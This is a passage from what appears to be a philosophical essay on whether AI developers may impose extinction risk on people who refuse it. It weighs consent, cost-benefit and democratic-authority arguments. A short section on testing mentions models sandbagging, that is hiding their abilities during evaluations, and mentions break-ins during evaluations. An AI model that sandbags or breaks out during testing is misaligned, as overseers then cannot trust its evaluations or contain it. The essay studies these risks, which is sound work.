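This finding weakens the argument that people have implicitly accepted AI risk. If people will accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of death each year from a sport they have chosen, Starr's ratio implies that they would accept only about one in a million from a risk others impose on them. Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction within ten years comes to roughly 1% a year, which is 10,000 times that limit. The lower limit applies to AI users too, because giving up chatbots would not reduce their risk of extinction.

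*Facts and Fears* (2009) reports that later studies of risk perception by Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein cast doubt on Starr's explanation for the ratio of 1,000. The three researchers suspected that people dislike many involuntary risks for other reasons, such as their potential for catastrophe. Their explanation wouldn't help AI companies, since the risk from AI is both involuntary and potentially catastrophic.

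A more basic problem with Starr's method is that putting up with a risk isn't the same as accepting it. People may live beside a power station because the rent is low, or because they don't know about the four deaths. Wong adds that the method needs an objective measure to show that two technologies are equally risky. Geoengineering is too uncertain for that, and so is AI. The method also assumes that the values people show in one setting, such as the market, apply in others and stay the same over time. And it gives the decision to whoever does the measuring. An analyst could conclude from the nurse's driving and electricity use that she accepts a certain level of risk from AI, even though she wrote a letter refusing it. Her conduct is at best evidence of her views, which she has already stated.

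### What people would agree to

AI companies could instead appeal to hypothetical consent, arguing that people would agree if they understood what the technology might do for them. Wong notes that this appeal can take an ideal form, based on what fully rational people would choose under fair conditions, as in the philosopher John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971), or a less ideal form that allows for scarcity and unequal power. Either form of hypothetical consent is much easier to get than the other two kinds of consent, because nobody has to be asked.

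The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made the standard objection in 1975, in an essay on Rawls. A hypothetical contract, Dworkin wrote, is no contract at all. He imagined owning a painting whose value he didn't know. He would have sold it for $100 on Monday if someone had offered, but on Tuesday he finds out that it is valuable. A buyer can't go to court on Wednesday and demand the painting for $100 because Dworkin would have taken that price on Monday. The objection still applies if the appeal is to what people would choose with more information rather than less, as an AI company would say its appeal is. A buyer couldn't take the painting and leave its full price on the table, even if any sensible owner would have sold.

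Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, sets out a second objection to hypothetical consent before defending a limited role for it. Suppose an unconscious patient needs a blood transfusion to survive. Giving her one seems permissible because she would consent if she were awake. But she would consent because she wants to live, so her wish to live seems to justify the transfusion, and her hypothetical consent seems to add nothing. Similarly, if people would agree to AI risk because AI will cure diseases, the company could appeal to the cures directly, without mentioning consent.

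Enoch replies with a second unconscious patient, a Christian Scientist whose religion forbids transfusions. She has equally good reasons to go on living, but a doctor should hesitate more over treating her, and the natural explanation is that she would have refused. Nor does the doctor need to know whether the first patient would have agreed because she feared death, obeyed doctors blindly or wanted to finish a philosophy paper. So what a person would say can matter in its own right. Enoch also imagines an unconscious patient who would refuse only because he is afraid of needles. He thinks the doctor may treat this patient, because the patient doesn't identify with his fear as the Christian Scientist identifies with her faith.

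In Enoch's view, actual consent protects both non-alienation, which means living in accordance with one's own deepest commitments, and sovereignty, which means having the final say over certain matters. He illustrates sovereignty with his daughter, who is worried about his health and won't pass him the salt. None of his deep commitments depends on salty food, but once he insists, she should pass it because the decision is his. Hypothetical consent can sometimes satisfy the concern for non-alienation, as it does for the unconscious patient, but not the concern for sovereignty, because what someone would have decided under other conditions doesn't change who gets to decide.

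Most people exposed to AI risk are awake and able to answer a question, as the nurse has done. Telling her that she would agree if she were better informed is like telling Enoch that a healthier version of him wouldn't want the salt, except that her life is at stake. Enoch thinks sovereignty matters a great deal in politics too. A dictatorship that ruled in line with everyone's deepest commitments would still be a dictatorship, and he calls attempts to base political authority on hypothetical consent "hopeless." He concedes that fitting those commitments would count in an arrangement's favor. Hypothetical consent might therefore still guide decisions for people who cannot be asked, including those not yet born.

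It is also unclear what better-informed people would say about AI. Hubinger and LeCun both know far more about it than almost anyone, and they disagree about whether extinction is a serious danger. Even if people knew the odds, they might still disagree about whether to accept the risk. Wong points out that geoengineering could change the conditions of human life so much that people's answers would depend on their different ideas of a good life, and no neutral set of conditions would suit all of them. The same is true of superintelligence, which some people hope for and others would not want even if it were safe.

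### When refusing would be wrong

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the political philosopher David Estlund argues that a refusal to consent can fail to count if refusing is morally wrong, just as consent can fail to count if someone gives it at gunpoint. He calls this "normative consent." In his main example, a flight attendant is organizing help for the injured after a plane crash. She tells a passenger named Joe that she needs him to do as she says, and he refuses. Estlund thinks Joe is under her authority anyway, just as if he had agreed, because he had a duty to agree.

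Normative consent can't apply to every refusal. Enoch cites Estlund for the point that nothing can replace actual consent to sex once a person has said no. Enoch also thinks normative consent is especially open to the objection that imagined consent adds nothing. Whatever makes it wrong for Joe to refuse, presumably the needs of the injured, seems enough by itself to explain why he must help.

The nurse does not seem to do wrong by refusing, if the risk is anywhere near what Hubinger believes. A living kidney donor's chance of dying from the operation is well under one in a thousand, and the donation may save someone's life, yet hardly anyone thinks that people act wrongly by keeping both kidneys. A duty to accept a 10% chance of death for other people's cures would be far more demanding. Unlike Joe, who is refusing to help people who are already hurt, she is also refusing on behalf of patients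 and children who face the same danger.

But if the risk were one in a billion and the cures were nearly certain, her refusal would look more like a neighbor's refusal to let someone make toast. Estlund's theory would then let the company disregard it. This is an attractive answer to Hansson's worry that a single person could veto any large project, because it removes only the vetoes that nobody should cast. But no one can tell which refusals are wrong without first deciding how large the risk is and how much benefit would justify it, and people disagree about both. A company that appealed to normative consent would be deciding both questions in its own favor.

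The theory also concerns authority, meaning the power to give someone a duty to obey, whereas AI companies want to expose the nurse to danger, not to make her obey them. Estlund uses the idea to defend democratic government, which it suits better. It might be wrong for the nurse to reject the result of a fair vote on AI, even though she does nothing wrong by refusing the risk when a company imposes it.

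## The view that a fair or beneficial risk needs no permission

A defender of AI companies could grant that the nurse has refused the risk but deny that her refusal decides whether the companies may impose it. Drivers may endanger pedestrians without asking them, because pedestrians benefit from cars too and the danger to each of them is small. On this view, the companies owe the nurse a good justification but don't need her permission.

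In *Should GPT exist?* (2023), Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI, offered a version of this view in reply to people who wondered what right the company had to release its models. He asked who had given earlier entrepreneurs the right to release the printing press, electric power and cars. Nobody had, and few people now wish those entrepreneurs had waited. But none of them thought their invention had a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone, so the precedents don't show that AI's benefits are worth its risks.

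### Adding up gains and losses

The simplest justification for imposing a risk without permission is that the total expected benefit exceeds the total expected harm, and that no alternative does better. Governments reason this way when they decide which roads need crash barriers. On this view, permission does not matter in itself, although people's fear and anger at not being asked would count as harms.

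The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that about 170,000 people die every day of disease, aging and other causes. At that rate, ordinary causes kill 80 million people, the expected toll of a 1% chance of extinction, in about 15 months. Suppose superintelligence could prevent nearly all ordinary deaths, and waiting two years would lower the risk of extinction by only one percentage point. Then waiting would cost more lives than it saved. (Counting deaths does favor haste, because most people who die of ordinary causes are old, while extinction would also kill every child.)

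The answer also depends on whose lives count. Häggström cites Bostrom's older estimate that 10^16 people might yet live on Earth. If their lives count, even a one-in-a-million chance of extinction means an expected loss of 10 billion lives, more than the number of people now alive. Bostrom showed in 2003 that such a calculation could justify very long delays if they made extinction less likely. His 2026 paper sets future generations aside. A company that appeals to the greatest total benefit would have to explain why it also leaves them out.

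### The Faust parameter

Aaronson defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest chance of existential catastrophe they would accept in order for everyone to learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He confessed that his own might be as high as 2%. Häggström describes the figure more broadly, as the chance of extinction below which Aaronson would let AI development continue.

Some readers mistook Aaronson's 2% for a forecast. He corrected them in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, but his actual forecast happened to be about the same. He gave the race to build generative AI around a 2% chance of playing a central part in human extinction, and at least as high a chance of playing a central part in saving humanity.

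One of Häggström's two replies is that if GPT-5 had even a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, it would kill 8,000 people on average, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on." He doesn't treat this as decisive, because decision theorists still dispute whether multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses leads to sensible decisions. Someone who judges a risk by adding up its gains and losses wouldn't treat it as decisive either, because they would also want to know how many lives GPT-5 might save.

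His stronger reply is that if 2% is acceptable for GPT-5, it is presumably acceptable for GPT-6 too, and for each new Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. The chance of surviving n such releases is 0.98^n, which falls below one half at the 35th. This overstates the total risk somewhat because it assumes that the risks are independent, when one model turning out to be safe is evidence that a slightly better one will be. Aaronson could answer that his 2% was meant to cover all of AI, which would allow each of 35 releases a risk of about 0.06%. But then somebody would have to divide the allowance among competing companies, any of which could use up all of it.

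Aaronson has since become much more worried. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), he wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that superintelligence could kill everyone, was right about the greatest challenge civilization would face. Thinking AI is more dangerous needn't change how much danger he would accept. The same post discusses an OpenAI model's solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. People already have that solution without having built superintelligence, so it can't count as a benefit of taking the next risk.

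Aaronson's figure, whatever it is today, measures how much risk he himself would accept. He may be willing to take a 2% chance of death to learn what came before the Big Bang, but the nurse may not care about the answer.

### Surgery for a fatal condition

Bostrom appeals to nearly everyone's interest in staying alive. He thinks developing superintelligence is more like a dangerous operation for a patient with severe heart disease than like Russian roulette, because everyone alive today will die within decades if medicine doesn't improve.

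In his basic model, people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence goes well, it holds everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that it kills everyone immediately, building it raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x must be below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

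Since developers could also wait while researchers make the technology safer, Bostrom adds a second model in which the risk falls by a fixed proportion each year, while people die at a rate of 2.5% a year. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, then under his equations the best plan is to wait a little over nine years and go ahead when the chance of extinction is still about 19%. At that point, another year of safety work would lower that chance by about two percentage points, but the loss from people dying before they could benefit would be about as large.

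More elaborate versions of the model allow for impatience, a better quality of life after success, and dislike of risk. In most of them, the best delay is months or a few years, and Bostrom suggests moving quickly toward advanced AI and then pausing briefly before deploying it in full. An appendix in the forum edition of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* covers people who are strongly averse to risk. If safety research is making no progress, the best choice in the model even for them is to launch at once when the risk is 50%, but never to launch when it is 80%.

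Bostrom concedes that few people would flip a coin to either double their remaining lifespan or die immediately, even though the gamble leaves their life expectancy unchanged. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He complains that Bostrom never mentions consent, and calls it paternalism to override people's actual preferences for the sake of a longer life. He asks for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population to such a risk.

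When a commenter on the forum edition made a similar complaint, Bostrom replied that the patient presumably makes the final decision about surgery, and that an analysis can help inform it. That is a fair defense of the paper, which also says that it doesn't support any particular policy on its own. But it means the paper is not an argument for going ahead without permission. Since surgery requires the patient's consent, the comparison supports asking the public for permission.

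### Justifying the risk to each person

A gain in average life expectancy can also conceal losses to particular people. Bostrom notes that the risk in his model could represent the share of humanity expected to die, in which case a 10% chance that everyone dies is equivalent to the certain death of 10% of people. If everyone knew who the 10% were, those people would have a complaint that no gain in average life expectancy could answer.

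T. M. Scanlon's moral theory, contractualism, gives weight to such complaints. Under this theory, an act is wrong if every principle that would allow it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. The test is whether the nurse has a good enough reason to object, given what other people would lose if she got her way, and not whether she has agreed or would agree.

Johann Frick applied the theory to risk in "Contractualism and Social Risk" (2015). He imagines a virus that will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated, and a government that can produce only one of two vaccines. The first would save every child but leave each with a paralyzed leg. With the second, each child would have a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying and would otherwise be unharmed, so about 1,000 children would almost certainly die. Frick thinks the government may choose the second vaccine because it gives every child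 better prospects. A loving parent deciding for just one child would choose it too.

He contrasts this with a vaccine that would fully protect 999,000 children but is useless for 1,000 others whom doctors can already identify. The expected number of deaths is the same, but Frick thinks the government would be wrong to choose this vaccine over the first one, because each of the 1,000 would certainly die so that other children could avoid a limp. He judges a policy by each person's prospects before anyone knows who will be harmed, which philosophers call ex ante justification. Holm defends the rival view that people's complaints depend on what actually happens to them.

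A lottery that selected people for lethal medical experiments is an awkward case for Frick, because it might improve everyone's prospects if the experiments led to enough cures. He rules it out by requiring that each stage of a plan be justifiable on what people know at that stage. Once the lottery has been drawn, the doctors would have to kill a particular person who has nothing to gain. Applied to AI, this requirement means a company needs a new justification for each model, and can't rely on an optimistic forecast from years earlier if the next model looks dangerous.

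Extinction from AI is like the second vaccine in one way, since nobody is picked out in advance to die for the others. But unlike Frick's children, people exposed to AI don't all face the same prospects. Suppose someone can expect L more years without advanced AI and G extra years if it goes well. If p is the chance that it kills everyone right away, she gains on average when (1 − p)(L + G) > L, or p < G/(L + G). If success adds ten years to everyone's life, a sick or elderly person with five years left gains on average at any risk below 67%. The limit is 20% for someone with 40 years left, perhaps the nurse, and 12% for a young child with 75 years left.

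So no single level of risk suits everyone. At 15%, the elderly person and the nurse gain on average and the child loses. Bostrom also notes this conflict of interests, and argues that a policy that gives priority to the worst off should aim for an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have the least to lose and the most to gain. This is the best answer to the suspicion that only the rich would want to take the risk. But it depends on the benefits reaching poor people, and Bostrom leaves aside how countries would share them. It is also hard to justify sacrificing a child with a long life ahead, even if she is healthy and well off.

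### Comparing AI now with safer AI later

The figures above compare building AI now with never building it. Frick's children would die without a vaccine, but most people alive today could wait some years for AI, and some developers say people should wait. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, as saying that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. If safety research works, the alternative to building AI now is a later and safer system, and G should include only the years a person would lose by waiting for it.

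For the table below, suppose that waiting would make AI completely safe, but that the elderly person would lose nine of her ten extra years by waiting, the nurse two and the child one. The last two columns show how many years each person would gain or lose on average if a company went ahead now at a 15% risk. All the figures are invented for illustration.

| Years left without AI | Highest risk worth taking, compared with no AI | Highest risk worth taking, compared with safe AI later | Result of a 15% risk, compared with no AI | Result of a 15% risk, compared with safe AI later |
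|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | 60% | +7.75 years | +6.75 years |
| 40 | 20% | 4% | +2.5 years | −5.5 years |
| 75 | 12% | 1% | −2.75 years | −11.75 years |

Comparing AI now with safe AI later, instead of with no AI, makes a large difference to the nurse and the child. If the three people stand for groups of equal size, a 15% risk produces a net gain compared with no AI but a net loss compared with waiting. The elderly person has the strongest individual complaint when the alternative is no AI, because they would lose more from a ban than the child would from going ahead, but the child has the most to lose when the alternative is safe AI later.

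Someone who expects much longer lives would be less cautious, because dying during the wait would then mean losing centuries of life. But even on Bostrom's basic figures, if completely safe AI were available in ten years, launching now would be worthwhile only if the risk were below about 21%, far less than 97%. The case for waiting would be weaker if safety research failed or the wait brought little improvement.

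### A fair exchange of risks

Hansson, who objected that informed consent would give everyone a veto, proposed another standard in "Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance" (2003). He starts from a right not to be exposed to risk, which he thinks a fair exchange can override. On his view, exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. For example, drivers endanger one another, and in return all of them can get to work.

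Hansson's standard is stricter than adding up gains and losses, because benefits to other people can't make up for one person's loss. It can also be stricter than contractualism. At a 15% risk with no prospect of later AI, a contractualist might side with the elderly person, who would lose more from a ban than the child would from going ahead. Hansson's standard seems to rule out going ahead, since the gamble makes the child worse off.

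A defender of AI could reply that the relevant system is modern technology as a whole. Electricity and vaccines have helped the child enormously, so she might be better off overall even if AI, taken alone, is bad for her. But one could justify almost any reckless project by counting it as part of a system that broad. It seems fairer to ask whether the child would be better off in a system that kept the vaccines and left out the risk from AI.

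The exchange also has to be fair. The nurse might endanger Altman slightly by driving past him, but nothing she does gives him a one-in-ten chance of dying. AI executives would also die in an extinction, but they chose the risk and would own far more of the gains if it turned out well. Companies could make the exchange fairer by sharing profits or supplying new medicines cheaply. That might be enough to justify the risk of a hacked account, since the victim would still be alive to enjoy the benefits, but it is no substitute for reducing the risk of extinction.

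In *The Ethics of Risk* (2013), Hansson added that people should have as much influence over a risk as they can have without losing the benefits that justify it. So his account gives the public a say without requiring each person's consent.

### Who judges whether the risk is justified

All these standards need someone to estimate the risk and the benefits. At present, developers make most of these estimates, and they have reasons to get them wrong. Suppose an AI executive with 40 years left expects success to bring ten extra years of life, along with fame and a fortune that he values as much as another 30 years. His limit is then 50%, while the nurse's is 20%. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) found that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish people should be willing to take even bigger risks.

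Häggström describes a precedent from the Manhattan Project. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them concluded in a report that this was very unlikely, but they wrote that further work was "highly desirable." The project went ahead anyway. Scientists now know that the atmosphere could not have ignited, but those in charge did not know it then. Häggström finds a similar mixture of reassurance and doubt in OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, which said the model was "probably not yet capable of" replicating on its own and gathering resources, and that the risks needed more research.

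He argues that developers should have to show before release that the risk is small, and that their tests can't show this. Testers can try only a tiny fraction of the situations a model will meet. A capable model might also hide its abilities during testing, which is called sandbagging. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework listed sandbagging among the abilities it did not yet test for. Testing can also be dangerous, as the break-ins during Anthropic's evaluations later showed.

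Defenders of the benefit view can fairly reply that bias is a reason to have someone else do the calculation, but doesn't show that a beneficial risk needs consent. A patient who distrusts her surgeon's advice can get a second opinion. But independent experts disagree about AI risk far more than doctors disagree about most operations, and they would also have to weigh the child's prospects against the elderly person's. Because that isn't a technical question, expertise in neural networks doesn't give anyone the right to answer it for other people.

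### Being at another's mercy

Suppose a company estimated a risk accurately, kept it low enough that everyone on Earth would benefit, and shared the gains fairly. Imposing the risk might still be wrong. Kritika Maheshwari and Sven Nyholm argue in "Dominating Risk Impositions" (2022) that imposing a risk can wrong people by dominating them, even if it never leads to harm. To dominate someone is to have power over her that she can't control. The standard example in political philosophy is a slave with a kind master. The master may never hurt her, but she is unfree because he could do so whenever he liked.

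This explains part of what is wrong with an AI company deciding by itself how much risk eight billion people should bear. A company that accepts a 1% risk this year could accept 5% next year, and most of the people exposed could do nothing about it. This is true even if the company has good intentions and accurate estimates, because it is free to abandon both.

One reply is that domination, or being in someone's power, isn't always a serious wrong. A crew that airlifts an unconscious climber off a mountain has power over whether she lives, and nobody thinks it should have left her there. If AI were as likely to save people as the crew is, and they would die waiting for it, domination might be worth accepting. But unlike the climber, most people exposed to AI can be asked for permission and have time to wait.

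A second reply is that everyone has some power to endanger everyone else, so the objection would also condemn ordinary driving. It probably doesn't, because drivers are subject to speed limits and courts, and pedestrians have some say over both. Similarly, people would be less at an AI company's mercy if they controlled an institution that could stop it, and this wouldn't require each person's consent. The nurse might still have to bear a risk she had refused, but the company would no longer make that decision.

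## The view that an elected legislature can give permission

In a democracy, an elected legislature usually decides whether to stop a company or let it go ahead. If Congress passed a law that let companies build superintelligence, the nurse would have to live with a risk she had refused, just as people who vote against a tax still have to pay it. But in Häggström's car, two passengers can't vote to jump the bridge with the third on board. Anyone who thinks a legislature can give AI companies permission has to explain why a larger majority can impose a risk on people who refuse it when two passengers can't.

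### An equal say when people disagree

In *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, the political philosopher Thomas Christiano (2011) derives the authority of legislatures from equality. He starts with people who share a "common world", in which nearly all of each person's basic interests depend on everyone else's. Most countries are like this, because everyone relies on the same laws, courts and schools. People in them have roughly equal stakes in how their society develops, but they disagree about what justice requires, and each judges with some bias. If one group imposed its view, everyone else could see that their judgment counted for less. Christiano concludes that people who disagree about the law can publicly treat one another as equals only by giving each an equal say.

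Viehoff (2014), in *Democratic Equality and Political Authority*, defends a similar reason for the losers of a vote to obey a law they dislike: everyone had an equal say in it, and disobeying fails to respect that equality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on democracy, Peter Singer argues that people who insist on their own way of arranging a shared life are each claiming to be its dictator, and that a vote is a fair compromise between them. The nurse could object that she wants a say only over her own life, not a dictator's power over others. But when the risk is extinction, nobody can give her that say without deciding for everyone else too.

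Christiano's argument explains part of the difference between a country and Häggström's car. Citizens have to live under common rules for decades, while people who share a taxi can go their separate ways. But the argument doesn't address the third passenger's other complaint, that five minutes isn't worth anyone's life. If Congress voted to run the same risk for the same gain, its vote would hardly seem better than the passengers'.

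Christiano also finds it hard to see how, if a majority might violate the rights of a minority, giving power to an even smaller minority would reliably help. He has authoritarian governments in mind, but the same argument answers people who would trust AI developers over voters, since the board of an AI company is smaller than such a government.

### Why a mistaken law might still bind

An equal say can't fully explain why a vote has authority, because a coin toss is just as fair. Suppose Congress held months of hearings on AI and then flipped a coin instead of voting. Everyone would have equal influence on the outcome, since no one would have any, but the result would seem to have much less authority than a vote. Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, infers that votes matter partly because people's views tend to be better than chance.

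*Democratic Authority* (Estlund 2008) argues that even when the quality of decisions matters, expertise alone doesn't give anyone the right to make them for others. Estlund calls the contrary assumption the expert/boss fallacy and asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor knows more than her patient, but her right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Estlund thinks political power needs a justification acceptable to every "qualified" point of view. Crazy and vicious views don't qualify, so a Nazi's objection carries no weight. Hubinger's and LeCun's opposing views of AI risk are neither crazy nor vicious, so neither expert could rule the rest of us on the ground that he knows best.

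Estlund argues that democratic laws have authority because they come from a procedure that does better than chance, and better than any other procedure that all qualified points of view could accept. He compares it to trial by jury. Even when a jury gets the verdict wrong, neighbors may not punish someone it acquitted, and a jailer may not release someone it convicted. The verdict binds them because trials, with their evidence and cross-examination, tend to get things right. He argues that people who never agreed to the system should still accept it because it would have been wrong to refuse, an idea he calls normative consent.

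By the same reasoning, a law on AI could bind the nurse even if Congress had misjudged the risk. She could campaign for its repeal, but it would be wrong for her to sabotage a data center. It is less clear whether the law would also make it permissible for a company to endanger her. The jury example offers some support for thinking it would, since the jailer does nothing wrong by holding an innocent man after a proper trial. But the jailer is carrying out a public duty, while the company would be choosing to do something the law only permits.

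A jury that slept through the evidence would have no authority, and Estlund accepts that a democracy of mostly selfish, uninformed voters wouldn't have it either. He doesn't think voters' poor scores on political quizzes prove they are that bad, because parents also do poorly on surveys about raising children and may still raise them well. Legislators learn about road safety from crashes and can correct a bad law when deaths rise. AI is a harder case than most because they have no record of AI catastrophes to learn from, so it is difficult to know whether their decisions about one would be better than chance.

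"Better than chance" is also a low standard for accepting a risk of killing everyone. American juries must agree unanimously to convict someone of a serious crime, and a legislature could require a two-thirds majority to approve such a risk. But supermajority rules favor the status quo, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Companies are now free to build AI, so requiring two-thirds for any AI law would help them. A ban that only a two-thirds vote could lift would instead make it harder for them to build.

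### A good government and a right to govern

Simmons (1999), in *Justification and Legitimacy*, thinks that philosophers too often confuse the question of whether it is good to have a certain kind of state with the question of whether a particular state has the right to rule a particular person. A gym might be good value and run on sound principles, but it can't charge people who never joined. Similarly, a state that protected everyone's rights would have no special claim to rule people it had conquered. Simmons defends Locke's view that the right to rule someone comes from that person's free consent.

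He thinks loyalty isn't enough, because governments can produce it by indoctrination, and people have often come to feel obliged to those who merely had power over them. A state can also have a right to rule some of its people but not others. Congress might have authority over an immigrant who swore an oath of citizenship, but not over the nurse, who was born in the country and never agreed to anything.

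If so, Congress couldn't accept the risk on her behalf. It might still be entitled to stop the companies. A passerby with no authority over the roulette player or her sleeping housemate may stop the player from firing at the housemate, but he can't give her permission to fire. Similarly, a legislature needs a weaker right to forbid a grave danger than to allow one on other people's behalf. (A ban would need a stronger defense if it prevented AI from saving lives.) A company that denied Congress's authority over AI would therefore undermine any permission it had from Congress before it undermined a prohibition.

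Few people accept Simmons's view in full, because it implies that most governments have no right to most people's obedience. But his distinction is useful even to those who reject his conclusion. Evidence that AI companies are careful, or that their products do good, shows at most that it is good to have such companies, not that they have the right to decide for the nurse.

### Companies that decide for everyone

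The political philosopher Chiara Cordelli argues that private organizations lack the authority to make certain decisions, however well they make them. Her book *The Privatized State* is about governments that hand public work to private providers, for instance by letting a contractor decide who qualifies for benefits. She follows Kant in holding that people are free only if their plans don't depend on somebody else's private will. In her view, they need rights that everyone must respect, and only a public body acting in everyone's name can settle what those rights are.

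In *The Privatized State*, a reply to critics of the book of the same name, Cordelli (2024) gives the example of someone who lives on a philanthropist's gifts. The gifts only add to her options, but her life still depends on the decisions of someone who answers to nobody. Having ten philanthropists to choose from might help her escape a cruel one, but she would still depend on private will. If that is right, competition between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google does nothing to free the public from that kind of dependence either.

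AI companies aren't contractors doing the government's work, so the argument needs an extra step. Choosing how large a chance of death eight billion people must bear differs from an ordinary business decision, such as pricing a chatbot, because it settles where each person's right against risk begins. Nozick had already observed that nobody is entitled to settle this for everyone without a central authority. Carmakers also endanger strangers, but within limits that a legislature has set.

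Cordelli allows that private organizations may keep operating provisionally in an already privatized state if they are committed to ending the arrangement. AI companies that call for regulation might claim this kind of temporary permission. To deserve it, they would have to support laws that actually took the decision to impose risk away from them.

Some writers want public participation that goes well beyond electing legislatures. Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *Position: The Right to AI*, hold that everyone whose life AI shapes has a right to help govern it, including a say over how much risk is acceptable, through means such as local AI councils and public audits. Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, opposes broad, direct participation of this kind. He objects, among other things, that it answers no real demand for legitimacy, duplicates existing forms of governance,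 and takes up so many resources that it leads to injustice.

Cordelli's argument applies to AI development only if someone needs to make it legitimate. One reason to doubt this is that people demand legitimacy from governments because governments give orders and jail those who disobey, and a chatbot does neither. That is a good reason not to hold a referendum on a chatbot's tone of voice, but it is a poor reply about a risk of death, which leaves people less choice than an order does because they can't disobey it. The complaint about duplication is compatible with leaving AI to Congress, but it holds only where existing institutions have done the job. *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* (Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues, 2025) argues that several common arguments against democratizing AI rest on misconceptions, and adds that people still don't agree on what "democratizing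 AI" means. An act of Congress is democratic in a fairly ordinary sense, and someone could favor one while rejecting local AI councils.

### Whether people may opt out

Some critics of geoengineering argue that it can't be democratic because nobody could opt out of a changed climate. Horton, Reynolds and colleagues (2018), in *Solar Geoengineering and Democracy*, answer that letting people opt out "is simply not how democracy, or any government, works." People have to agree to set up a state, at least in theory, but once it exists they can't choose which of its laws affect them. If they could, anyone might stop paying for a service while still enjoying it. Similarly, if a law banned a cheap but dirty manufacturing process and factory owners could opt out, the pollution would continue.

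That example gives AI companies less support than it seems to, because the factory's owners want to opt out of a duty not to harm others, whereas the nurse wants to opt out of being harmed. Her position is like that of the neighbors who breathe the factory's smoke. Still, Horton and colleagues are right that a general power to opt out would work as a veto, which is the problem Hansson raised about informed consent.

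Defenders of this view add that democracies routinely tax people, take their land for public projects and conscript them. Conscription is the closest precedent for AI, because it can kill people who never agreed to the risk. About 16 million Americans served in the Second World War, most of them draftees, and roughly 400,000 died. That is 2.5%, a little more than the 2% risk Aaronson once said he might accept. So a democracy has imposed a risk of this size on unwilling people, and many think it was right to. But the country was at war with enemies who had attacked it. The draft also exempted children and let conscientious objectors serve in other ways, while a law that allowed a risk of extinction could make no such exceptions.

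Informed consent might still have a place in collective decisions if it didn't always give each person a veto. Each person could instead have as much power over a project as she has at stake in it. Someone who might die because of a dam would then have more say than someone who would lose a view, and an owner couldn't withhold land that meant nothing to her from people who needed it to survive. With AI, this rule gives a strong claim to both the nurse and a cancer patient hoping for a cure, and they can't both have a veto. Since everyone's life is at stake, the result would be much like an ordinary vote, except that children would have more say because they have more years to lose.

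Horton and colleagues think one country would threaten democracy if it altered the climate against the wishes of the others, because people would have no meaningful part in a decision that affects them. An AI company that acts without any legislature's approval puts people in much the same position.

### What a majority can't give away

A majority can't authorize a company to kill the nurse. Locke thought that citizens couldn't consent to some things, including arbitrary rule, and that a government whose power came from consent couldn't do those things either. On Christiano's view, a legislature that knowingly violates the core of people's democratic or liberal rights loses its authority over that decision, however few people it wrongs. He thinks that barring a single innocent citizen from voting in an election or two would be enough to justify overturning the legislature's decision.

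Yet legislatures do permit activities that will kill people nobody can name in advance. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year, or roughly one in 8,500, and hardly anyone thinks the speed limit violates their rights. When legislators set a speed limit, they decide how much danger from other drivers a person has to put up with. They don't waive anyone's right not to be killed, because they have no authority to do so.

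A legislature can't permit just any level of risk. Suppose a law let people play Russian roulette on sleeping neighbors, with the neighbors picked at random so that everyone ran the same risk. Nobody would think the law made it permissible to pull the trigger. With one bullet in six chambers, the sleeper's chance of death is about 17%, which is comparable to Hubinger's estimate for extinction. AI offers benefits that roulette doesn't, which might raise the acceptable risk a good deal. But a risk of several percent seems to need a justification like the one for wartime conscription, that people would otherwise face something about as bad.

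Legislators might not believe Hubinger. If they considered the evidence honestly and concluded that the risk was one in a million, Estlund's comparison with juries would apply, and the legislature's decision could have authority even if it was wrong.

Christiano thinks a legislature loses authority over a persistent minority, a group that loses every vote, even when the majority means well. People who are cautious about AI wouldn't become a persistent minority by losing once, but they might if Congress voted on each new model and they lost every time. Christiano's remedies are partial self-government or strong rights of consultation. Self-government can't protect anyone from extinction, so consultation is the only remaining remedy.

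### Children

The argument from an equal say doesn't cover children, because they can't vote. About a fifth of Americans are under 18. Adults have to decide for them, and in medicine there are limits on what parents can decide. Parents can consent to a dangerous operation if it's for the child's own good, but not if it's for theirs. Courts have also ordered blood transfusions for children whose parents refused them on religious grounds.

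If lawmakers act for children in a similar way, they need a reason that is good for the children. In the earlier example, a child with 75 years left lost on average from a 15% risk. Adult voters might approve such a risk because most of them would gain from it, but they would then be accepting a danger for her that her parents couldn't accept in a hospital.

In 1986 the demographer Paul Demeny proposed letting parents cast extra votes for their children. This would give children's interests more weight only if parents voted for those interests. A mother who is dying of cancer, for example, has strong reasons of her own to want AI developed quickly. A limit on the risk, based on what a child stands to gain from AI, would protect children more reliably.

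### A vote that could be the last

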